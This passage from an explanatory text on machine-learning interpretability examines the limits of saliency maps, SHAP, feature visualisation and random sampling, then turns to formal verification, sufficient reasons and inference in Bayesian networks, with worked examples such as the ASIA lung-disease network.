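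Retraining also has a weakness, because it tests a new network rather than the one that made the prediction. Network A uses only oxygen, but in the hospital records low oxygen and age over 65 always go together. If an analyst removes oxygen and retrains, the new network can use age instead and predict just as well. Oxygen would then appear unimportant, although network A used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and recommend testing at several levels of removal.

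The test also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) suggests that Grad-CAM beat the paper's own method because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. Smoothing the other method's maps made the results similar. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the improvement must come from the way the test works. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness.

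### How the test changes the verdict: breast MRI

A heat map centred on a tumour is good evidence that a network has found it only if the map reflects how the network made its prediction. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen studied how much the results of testing this depend on the details of the test. They used 1,022 MRI samples from a public challenge, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They split these by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

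Their classifier was a vision transformer, a network that splits images into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to control how information passes between the patches. It processed each scan as a series of slices. It classified 57% of the test samples correctly and detected 53% of the malignant ones.

They compared seven kinds of saliency map, removing 5% of the patches at a time. They tried four ways of removing a patch: painting it black, painting it white, filling it with the darkest value in the scan, or masking its attention, which makes the transformer leave the patch out of its computation. The black and white values were far outside the range of any test scan. The table gives the average confidence in the deletion test for three of the saliency methods and for removing patches in random order. Lower confidence is better.

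| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention from successive layers, weighted by gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over each feature map.

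With black patches, all the maps scored about the same as random removal, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. The patches disrupted the prediction regardless of the order in which they were applied. With attention masking, the two best methods scored far better than random removal, so Poolpol and colleagues used masking for the rest of the study.

They also report that changing how patches were removed changed which method came first. But the gaps between the top two methods are at most 0.010, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so this part of the evidence is weak. The same applies to their finding that Gradient Attention Rollout beats Grad-CAM over the first 30% of removals, by 0.110 to 0.117.

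How the researchers handled classes made a larger difference. Grad-CAM draws a separate map for each class, while maps made from attention alone are the same for every class. The test measures confidence in one class, which gives Grad-CAM an advantage. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which took it from joint first to last among the saliency methods. Its insertion score fell from 0.637 to 0.528, close to the 0.505 for random order. The averaged version also used the absolute size of the gradients instead of discarding negative totals, which may explain some of the change.

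The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their test results. In the illustrated malignant case, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, though their test scores differed widely. In a case with no lesion, the maps from Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout looked quite different, though the two methods had almost equal scores overall. The study covers one task and one moderately accurate network, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. The problem with black patches is more likely to generalise, since Hooker and colleagues also found it in photographs.

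### The same output by a different route

A map can also do well on an insertion test for the wrong reason. For *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) wrote a program that searches directly for the map with the highest insertion score. On ResNet50, a widely used image network, its maps averaged 0.849, against 0.563 for Grad-CAM, but they were fragmented and noisy. The researchers then gave the program entirely black images, which contained nothing to explain, and asked for particular classes. On the convolutional networks, its patterns led to the requested class in at least 92.8% of cases.

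Zhang and McMillan next tested whether the partly restored images led to the prediction through the same internal features as the original image. For each original image, they switched off feature maps in a late layer one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced the network's confidence most, until the confidence had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those feature maps still off. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM kept 43% of its insertion score, so its result depended heavily on the features behind the original prediction. The optimised maps kept 82%. Switching off the same number of feature maps at random made almost no difference to any method. The images restored using the optimised maps were therefore mostly producing the right output through other features, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

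They reduced the problem by blocking any step of the search that would push the network's internal values further from their values on the original image. The resulting maps kept 42% of their insertion score when the important features were turned off. The score itself fell to 0.590, which was still above Grad-CAM's.

The severe rerouting appeared in maps optimised for the test, while the established methods in the main comparison all kept less than half their scores. The danger is therefore greatest for researchers who design or choose a method by its insertion score alone. A deletion test would have given some warning, because the optimised maps scored 0.207 on ResNet50, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.139. The internal check is also limited, because switching features off can put a network into an unnatural state, and a similar check on a vision transformer did not separate the optimised maps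 from two established methods.

### Features inside a language model

Researchers also score features inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tested whether SHAP could identify which of these features influence GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters.

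They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using 116 such features. They then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. To find out what the features did in GPT-2 itself, they increased each one and measured the change in how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful".

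The methods agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of the effects, and none of the three methods reliably predicted the direction. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP picked out the features whose activity had changed with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.52.

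These results are weaker evidence about SHAP than they seem, because the SHAP scores explain the probe while the test measures GPT-2's output. If the probe relies on features that GPT-2 does not use when choosing between the two words, the scores can be faithful to the probe and still fail the test.

The scores might also miss the direction because the researchers averaged each feature's score over many reviews. In a version of the experiment with a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in the test reviews and in the baseline reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely due to chance. Scores for individual sentences matched the direction better, but the correlation was still only about 0.1.

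### An impossibility theorem

Experiments can only test particular methods on particular models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every method that has two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

- Completeness, as before, requires that φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f(X) over the baseline.
- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature's score depends only on its own function, value and baseline.

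The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved by up to some amount δ while the others stayed fixed. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher or lower value of a feature would improve her chances. She has two hypotheses, that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and she has to choose between them using only the scores. Let h be the probability that she answers "falls" after seeing a given set of scores. Then

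specificity = minimum of 1 − h(scores), over all models whose output rises

sensitivity = minimum of h(scores), over all models whose output falls

Each number is her chance of being right about the model that suits her rule least. If she ignores the scores and flips a coin, both are ½. If she always answers "falls", they are 0 and 1. Guessing always gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that no rule based on the scores can beat it:

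specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around x, and that some of the baseline lies in that range but more than δ away from x. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

The proof uses two models with the same scores but opposite behaviour near the input. In a simple example, there is one feature with x = 1, a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.5. One model is f(x) = x, and the other is g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5 and g(x) = 2 − x above that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. If the user answers "falls" with probability p when she sees a score of 1, she is right about f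 with probability 1 − p and about g with probability p, and these add up to 1.

With several features, linearity allows the same construction for each feature separately. Bilodeau and colleagues show that adjusting the slopes far from x can pair any local behaviour with any score. The gradient distinguishes the two models, since at the input it is 1 for f and −1 for g. The gradient lacks completeness, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature.

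Because the theorem describes the worst case over all possible models, the failures might be rare among networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues investigated this in two ways, first with a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time.

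They then ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wines, credit approvals, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish, and three contained small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test examples. To measure a feature's actual effect, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether the scores could show which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

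SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input did much better, but only on some of the tables. On the images, every method was close to guessing. But the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map. The results for tables are more relevant to practice, because a loan applicant asks about one feature at a time.

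### Asking the model directly

The theorem does not rule out every use of SHAP or Integrated Gradients. It does not apply to linear models, for which all the methods recover the model's behaviour exactly, or to features with only a few possible values, such as the four yes-or-no inputs of the pneumonia model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved it only for the marginal version of SHAP, though they expect a similar result for the conditional version. The scores also still correctly divide the difference between an output and its baseline among the features. The mistake is to infer from them what a change in a feature would do. The researchers give the example of an analysis of eligibility rules for cancer drug trials, in which a Shapley value close to zero was taken to mean that a rule had no effect on survival.

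They recommend stating exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model on altered inputs to find out. The analyst who reset the pneumonia patient's oxygen reading was doing this. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the model's output never changes faster than its input. By their formula, five random trials are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the number rises to roughly 20,000. Because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, this approach is better suited to questions about a few named features than to searching for which features matter.

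Outside auditors can use direct queries because these require only the model's outputs. They have good reason to do so, since whoever builds a model can manipulate its explanations. Sarpong and Commey include such manipulation among the common failures of feature attribution.

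## Why pictures of typical behaviour miss the worst case

A feature attribution explains one prediction. To see how a model behaves more generally, an analyst can plot its output over many inputs, or look for the inputs that make some part of it respond most strongly. These pictures can reveal patterns that no single prediction would show, but they leave out most possible inputs, perhaps including the ones on which the model fails.

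### Curves averaged over many cases

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. Suppose the pneumonia network took age in years. The analyst sets every patient's age to 40, leaves their other features alone, runs the network on all of them and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve:

PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ)]

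Here v is the chosen age and rᵢ stands for patient i's other features.

The average can hide an effect completely. One example is the function f = x₁ × x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the analyst sets x₁ to v, half the outputs are v and half are −v, so their average, PD(v), is 0 for every v. The curve is flat, just as it would be if the model ignored x₁. But raising x₁ by 1 changes every prediction by 1, upwards in half the cases and downwards in the rest. A drug dose that raised the predicted risk for men and lowered it equally for women could produce the same flat line.

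*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. For the product, the plot shows two crossing lines with slopes of +1 and −1, so the effect is obvious. With thousands of cases, however, the curves overlap, and *VINE* (2019) warns that this can obscure the interesting ones. An analyst may not see a single falling curve among 10,000 rising ones. A program that lists every case with a falling curve would be more reliable than inspecting the plot.

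Even that program would check only the cases in the dataset. Both kinds of plot also run the model on combinations of values that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old's record with the age changed to 90, so part of a curve may describe patients who do not exist.

### Images that activate a neuron most

Researchers who want to know what a single neuron in an image network detects often look at the photographs in a dataset that activate it most. If these all show dogs' ears, the neuron may be an ear detector. They can also synthesise an image for the purpose, which is called feature visualisation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Software computes the gradient of the neuron's activation a(x) with respect to every pixel, moves the pixels a small step η in that direction, and repeats:

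x ← x + η × ∂a(x)/∂x

The search usually finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, so a different starting image may lead to a different picture.

Both methods select an extreme for one neuron rather than an average, and that extreme may be far from the worst case for the whole model. A function's extremes also reveal little about its other values. The pneumonia points table gives a patient with all four signs the highest score, seven, and a patient with none the lowest, zero. A different table that gave one point for low oxygen and three for cough would have the same extremes, but a patient over 65 with low oxygen and no other signs would score two on it and four on the original.

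In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a theorem. They suppose that a user knows a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them, and must say whether the output for a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. No way of reading the visualisation can guarantee a correct answer for neural networks in general, for functions that only ever rise, or for weighted sums of several features. A guarantee is possible for very restricted functions, such as a straight line in one variable. Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on feature attributions, this result concerns what a method can guarantee and leaves open how often people guess right in practice.

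Their experiment on a real network gives more practical grounds for doubt. They synthesised an image for each class recognised by Inception-V1, an image classifier, and compared the activity these images and photographs caused in every layer. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity caused by a cat photograph resembled that caused by the synthetic "cat" image about as little as it resembled that caused by photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Synthetic images have odd colours and textures, so some difference in early layers is expected, but the mismatch continued into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The network therefore seems to reach the "cat" output by a different route for the synthetic image than for photographs of cats.

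Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely affecting its accuracy. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. Newer methods try to make the images more realistic. *VITAL* (2025) aligns synthetic images more closely with the distribution of real ones, and reports better scores than older methods on 90 neurons in intermediate layers. One of its two measures is how much more strongly a neuron responds to the synthetic images than to ordinary ones. A large difference shows that the neuron responds to the synthetic images, but not what else it responds to.

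### What a random sample can miss

Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 1,000. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 inputs contains no failures is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so more than a third of such samples would make the model look perfect. An analyst who examines 20 saliency maps has a 98% chance of never seeing one from a failure.

A clean sample does still limit how common failures can be. The analyst can look for the failure rate p at which a clean sample of n inputs would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

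(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 inputs without a failure, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In a health service that used the model on 100,000 patients a year, this would still allow up to about 300 failures a year. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million inputs without a failure, each with a known correct answer.

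Both calculations assume that the sample is drawn at random from the same population as the inputs the model will receive in use. Someone who wants the model to fail does not choose inputs at random. If a fraudster finds a kind of false claim that an insurer's model accepts, they can submit it every day, however rare it was in the test data.

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, causes the same problem without an adversary. The three pneumonia networks A, B and C gave identical predictions for every patient in the hospital's records, so no sample of those records could have revealed a difference between them. If a new clinic starts sending younger patients with low oxygen, the networks will return risks of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0.

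### Looking for shortcuts nobody has named

People may overlook a fault even when it is common enough to appear in a small sample. For example, a network may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the word "portable" on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts to people who do not know what to look for.

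The researchers created faulty networks by adding a signal to the training images of one class. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and the images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one case, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images of other classes. They classed a network as faulty if this switched its prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

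When an image contained the tag, saliency maps from the faulty networks did highlight it. On the hand X-rays, these maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that a network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

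The maps could not highlight the tag in images that didn't contain it. The researchers also checked whether the faulty networks' maps looked different from normal ones. For three of the four methods they did, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays. This is of little use to an analyst who has just one network and no sound copy to compare it with. A difference also wouldn't prove a fault, because maps can differ between two accurate networks trained from different starting points.

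They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who saw only a faulty model's predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations, but did not know about the possible shortcuts, gave a median of 3 with all three methods tested, which was not low enough to count as rejecting the model. Among participants who knew about the possible shortcuts, only those using TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to concepts that the user defines, rejected it, with a median of 2.

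*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. It too compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so it measures whether the explanations contain evidence of the shortcut. This is easier than getting someone who has only one model to notice that evidence.

Later work relies less on inspecting maps of test images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted an artificial patch in training images and examined a test image that the network misclassified as a result. Grad-CAM could not show the cause because the patch was not in the test image. The paper's method found the cause by tracing the prediction back to influential training images and the regions within them.

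*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers by testing candidates on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", it would use posts from the "Christianity" group that contain the word. If the classifier labels these "Atheism" more often than it does posts without the word, *UNMASK* tests the candidate further with altered texts. The screening requires enough such cases, and there would be none if the shortcut held without exception in the training data.

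*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (September 2026) reported a more encouraging result. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. A system that looks for concepts recurring across many explanations clearly identified three of the four, but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. The test was small and used planted faults, but the system did not need the shortcuts to be specified in advance. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which maps shortcuts in image models, still starts from known sensitive attributes.

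A shortcut leaves traces across many examples, which gives these systems something to find. A failure on one input in a million does not.

### Searching for a counterexample

Software can try to refute the claim that fever never lowers the predicted risk by searching for a patient for whom it does, for example by following the gradient towards inputs where fever adds least to the risk. This finds rare failures much better than random sampling does, and it suits adversarial settings because an attacker can search in the same way. But an unsuccessful search does not prove the claim, because it may have missed a counterexample.

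*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes SobolBox, an entry that samples a network's inputs evenly, refines the most extreme results and checks them against the property in question. Anyone can confirm a violation it finds by running the network on that input. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds, but its developer labels this answer "high-confidence but unsound".

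### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated region. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, describes the result as a certificate rather than a test score. For an image classifier, the region is usually one photograph and every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same.

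A verifier cannot run the network on every input in the region, so it calculates limits on what the network can output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method works out a range for each number in turn. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so it concludes that z lies between −4 and 4. The true range is −2 to 2, because z equals 2x₁. The method overestimates the range because it ignores that y₁ and y₂ cannot both be 2.

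Suppose the property to prove is z ≤ 3. The simple method gives an upper limit of 4, so it returns "unknown" even though the property is true. The verifier can then use a method that needs more computation but keeps track of how y₁ and y₂ depend on the inputs, which gives the exact range here. Or it can split the region in two, with x₂ below zero in one half and above zero in the other. The simple method gives an upper limit of 3 in each half, which proves the property. Verifiers for larger networks combine both techniques and keep splitting until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

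The number of splits can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For networks built from ReLU units, a common design that replaces negative values with zero, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing networks between two graphics processors. One reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the limits. The other halved peak memory but gave much looser limits on deeper networks. The looser limits were still correct, but a verifier can prove less with them.

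The table lists some of the networks that the 2025 competition set for its entrants.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small images with vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generating images of a vehicle at a given distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
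| Classifying photographs with VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The table lists the sizes of networks that verifiers attempted, whether or not any tool proved a property of them. For VGG16, some of the problems allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, because the people who proposed them simplified the design to make verification feasible. These models classified only about 60% of images correctly. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin reported a complete proof for one problem on a large network from the 100-class image task. Complete proofs are therefore possible for image networks with a few million parameters, at least for small changes to one image.

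Verifiers can also contain mistakes. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

A proof covers only its stated region, so proving that a classifier's answer is stable around one X-ray doesn't show that it is stable around the next patient's. The stable answer may also be wrong. Proofs about models that take tables or sensor readings as input can be more informative. For example, one set of competition problems includes checks that a network's prediction of an aircraft component's remaining life moves in the right direction as an input rises. The claim that fever never lowers the predicted risk of pneumonia has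 the same form.

### Reasons that are sufficient whatever the other features are

Verification can also explain individual predictions. On the pneumonia points table, the 70-year-old's low oxygen and cough are enough for a referral, because they give the four points needed whatever her age and temperature. Low oxygen and age over 65 are also enough. Each pair is a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Unlike a SHAP score, a sufficient reason covers the worst case and needs no baseline.

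For a neural network, an algorithm can start with every feature fixed, release them one at a time, and use a verifier to check whether the prediction could now change. If it could, the algorithm fixes that feature again. The features still fixed at the end are a sufficient reason. This can require solving one verification problem per feature, so it is feasible only for networks that can be verified fairly quickly. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds this up by starting with a smaller, simplified version of the network, built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The first answer may include more features than necessary, so the algorithm gradually restores detail to the network and shortens the list.

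*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) translates a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, into a logical circuit that can be used to list all the sufficient reasons for a decision and all the shortest ways to reverse it. Methods that pass each question to a logic solver can handle forests with more trees, but they do not produce the complete set of reasons as easily.

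### Checking a Bayesian network over all inputs

A Bayesian network, which represents the relations between variables as a graph with a probability table for each variable, can also be converted into a logical circuit. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) starts from the fact that a classifier with a fixed threshold is a function from features to "yes" or "no", even if it uses probabilities to compute the answer.

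The example classifier decides whether to admit a student based on four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, passing the entrance exam, and a good grade average. It admits anyone whose probability of admission is at least 0.5. The algorithm considers the features in order. Each answer leaves a smaller classifier with an updated probability, and the algorithm merges any two of these that would make the same decisions from then on. An applicant with work experience who has applied before, for instance, gets in only if her grades are good. The same is true of an applicant without work experience who is applying for the first time and passed the exam, so the two branches can share one final question about grades. The resulting diagram covers all 16 possible applicants with six questions and always gives the same decision as the Bayesian network.

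The diagram makes worst-case questions easy to answer. Software can use it to list every sufficient reason, or to check that a better result never turns an admission into a rejection. That check takes time proportional to at most the square of the diagram's size. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) uses the same approach to verify properties of a classifier's behaviour.

Shih and colleagues also tried it on a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91.0% accuracy. There are 65,536 possible voting records, and the diagram has 630 nodes. For one Republican, the program found 30 sufficient reasons. The shortest contained nine votes, and no reason for any decision was shorter. A LIME explanation could list three votes, but three votes never guarantee this classifier's decision. Anchors, an alternative the paper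 discusses, can be shorter, but they describe typical cases because their features make the same decision highly likely rather than certain.

The largest classifier in their timing tests had 22 features. Building the diagram is NP-hard even for the simplest kind of Bayesian network classifier, in which the features depend only on the class. The known limit on the diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of features. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) gives an algorithm with guarantees on time and size, and *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) extends this work to classifiers with more than two possible answers.

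The admissions example also shows that a person can read a model without having a guarantee about its behaviour. All the model's probabilities fit in a small table, which shows that 97% of admitted students have good grades, compared with 11% of rejected ones. The classifier still admits an applicant with poor grades and the other three features, because her probability of admission is 0.56. A reader of the table could easily miss this and conclude that nobody gets in without good grades, because the decision depends on how the numbers combine. A person can check every combination of four features by hand, but with 30 features they need a verifier, just as the owner of a neural network does.

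If the university's applicants change next year, everything the diagram proves about the classifier's decisions will still be true. But whether those decisions are good depends on the probabilities in the table, which may no longer describe the applicants.

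## How a Bayesian network reaches a conclusion and how people follow it

The admissions classifier took four known features and returned one decision. People can use many Bayesian networks to answer more varied questions. For example, a doctor can enter whatever she knows about a patient and get the probability of any other variable in the network.

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of conditional probability tables. Each node in the graph is a variable, with arrows pointing to it from its parents, and the arrows never form a cycle. Each variable's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. People often read the arrows as causal, but the probabilities alone do not justify this.

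The standard teaching example is ASIA, a small network about lung disease that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter introduced in 1988. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2011) uses it with these probabilities, which are illustrative rather than medical estimates.

| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | None | 0.01 |
| Smoking | None | 0.5 |
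| Tuberculosis | Visit to Asia | 0.05 after a visit, otherwise 0.01 |
| Lung cancer | Smoking | 0.1 for smokers, otherwise 0.01 |
| Bronchitis | Smoking | 0.6 for smokers, otherwise 0.3 |
| Tuberculosis or cancer | Tuberculosis, lung cancer | 1 if either is present, otherwise 0 |
| Abnormal X-ray | Tuberculosis or cancer | 0.98 if yes, otherwise 0.05 |
| Shortness of breath | Tuberculosis or cancer, bronchitis | 0.9 with both, 0.7 with only the first, 0.8 with only bronchitis, 0.1 with neither |

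A doctor can check each row against what she knows. If she thinks healthy lungs look abnormal on more than 5% of X-rays, for example, she knows which number to change.

Together, the tables give the probability of every possible patient, because the joint distribution is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Take a smoker with lung cancer, bronchitis, shortness of breath and an abnormal X-ray, who has not visited Asia and does not have tuberculosis. The probability of this combination is

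0.99 × 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.026

Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 combinations, so a single table of them all would need 255 separate numbers, while ASIA needs only 18. The saving is much greater in larger networks. ALARM, which Sevilla (2021) also uses in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, has 37 variables and 509 parameters, while a single table for it would need more than 100 billion numbers.

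### Which facts bear on which

The network needs so few numbers because each missing arrow is an assumption that some variables are independent. A rule called d-separation uses the graph to work out which ones. It considers every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and asks whether the path is open or blocked at each variable B along the way:

- In A → B → C or A ← B → C, the path is open until someone observes B, which blocks it.
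- In A → B ← C, the path is blocked until someone observes B or one of its descendants, which opens it.

A path is blocked if any node on it blocks it. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated, and learning one does not change the probability of the other. This holds whatever numbers are in the tables.

In ASIA, bronchitis does not affect the X-ray, but the two are connected through smoking. A patient with bronchitis is more likely to smoke, so she is more likely to have cancer and an abnormal X-ray. Once the doctor knows whether the patient smokes, learning whether she has bronchitis does not change the probability of an abnormal X-ray.

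Tuberculosis and lung cancer, by contrast, start out independent because their arrows meet at "tuberculosis or cancer", so a positive tuberculosis test would not change the probability of cancer. The X-ray result is a descendant of that variable. Once the doctor has seen it, the path opens and a tuberculosis test does affect the probability of cancer.

### Explaining away

In the ASIA network, half the people smoke, and the probability of cancer is 0.1 for smokers and 0.01 for non-smokers. Before any evidence, the probability of cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055. The same kind of calculation gives 0.0104 for tuberculosis.

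Suppose the patient's X-ray is abnormal. If she has cancer, the probability of this result is 0.98. If she does not, it is 0.98 with tuberculosis and 0.05 without, which averages

0.0104 × 0.98 + 0.9896 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0597

Bayes' rule combines these with the prior probability:

P(cancer | abnormal X-ray) = (0.055 × 0.98) / (0.055 × 0.98 + 0.945 × 0.0597) ≈ 0.489

A tuberculosis test can then change the answer in either direction.

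| Evidence | Probability of lung cancer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.055 |
| Abnormal X-ray | 0.489 |
| Abnormal X-ray, no tuberculosis | 0.533 |
| Abnormal X-ray, no tuberculosis, bronchitis | 0.596 |
| Abnormal X-ray, tuberculosis | 0.055 |

Ruling out tuberculosis removes one explanation of the abnormal X-ray, so cancer becomes slightly more likely. If tuberculosis is confirmed, the X-ray is no longer evidence of cancer, because a patient with tuberculosis has a 98% chance of an abnormal X-ray whether or not she also has cancer. The probability of cancer therefore returns to its original value. In this pattern, called explaining away, finding one cause of an effect makes its other possible causes less likely.

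A positive tuberculosis test reduces the probability of cancer from nearly a half to about one in eighteen. No single row of the table shows this result, and a doctor looking at the graph could easily assume that the test is irrelevant to cancer, because no arrow connects the two diseases.

The exact return to 0.055 also depends on a modelling choice. ASIA combines the two diseases into one variable before the X-ray, so having both makes an abnormal result no more likely than having one. A radiologist might disagree with this assumption, and could find it in the tables.

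### Why exact inference becomes expensive

The X-ray calculation used one table at a time, first combining the two probabilities for the X-ray with the probability of tuberculosis, then combining the result with the prior for cancer. Software can do this for a whole network with message passing, an algorithm in which each node repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of its evidence. Sevilla notes that message passing is exact if the graph has no loops when the direction of the arrows is ignored, and approximate otherwise.

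ASIA has a loop, because smoking affects shortness of breath through both cancer and bronchitis. An algorithm that treats these two routes as separate pieces of evidence can count the influence of smoking twice. Exact algorithms avoid this by grouping some variables, with a table covering every combination of their values.
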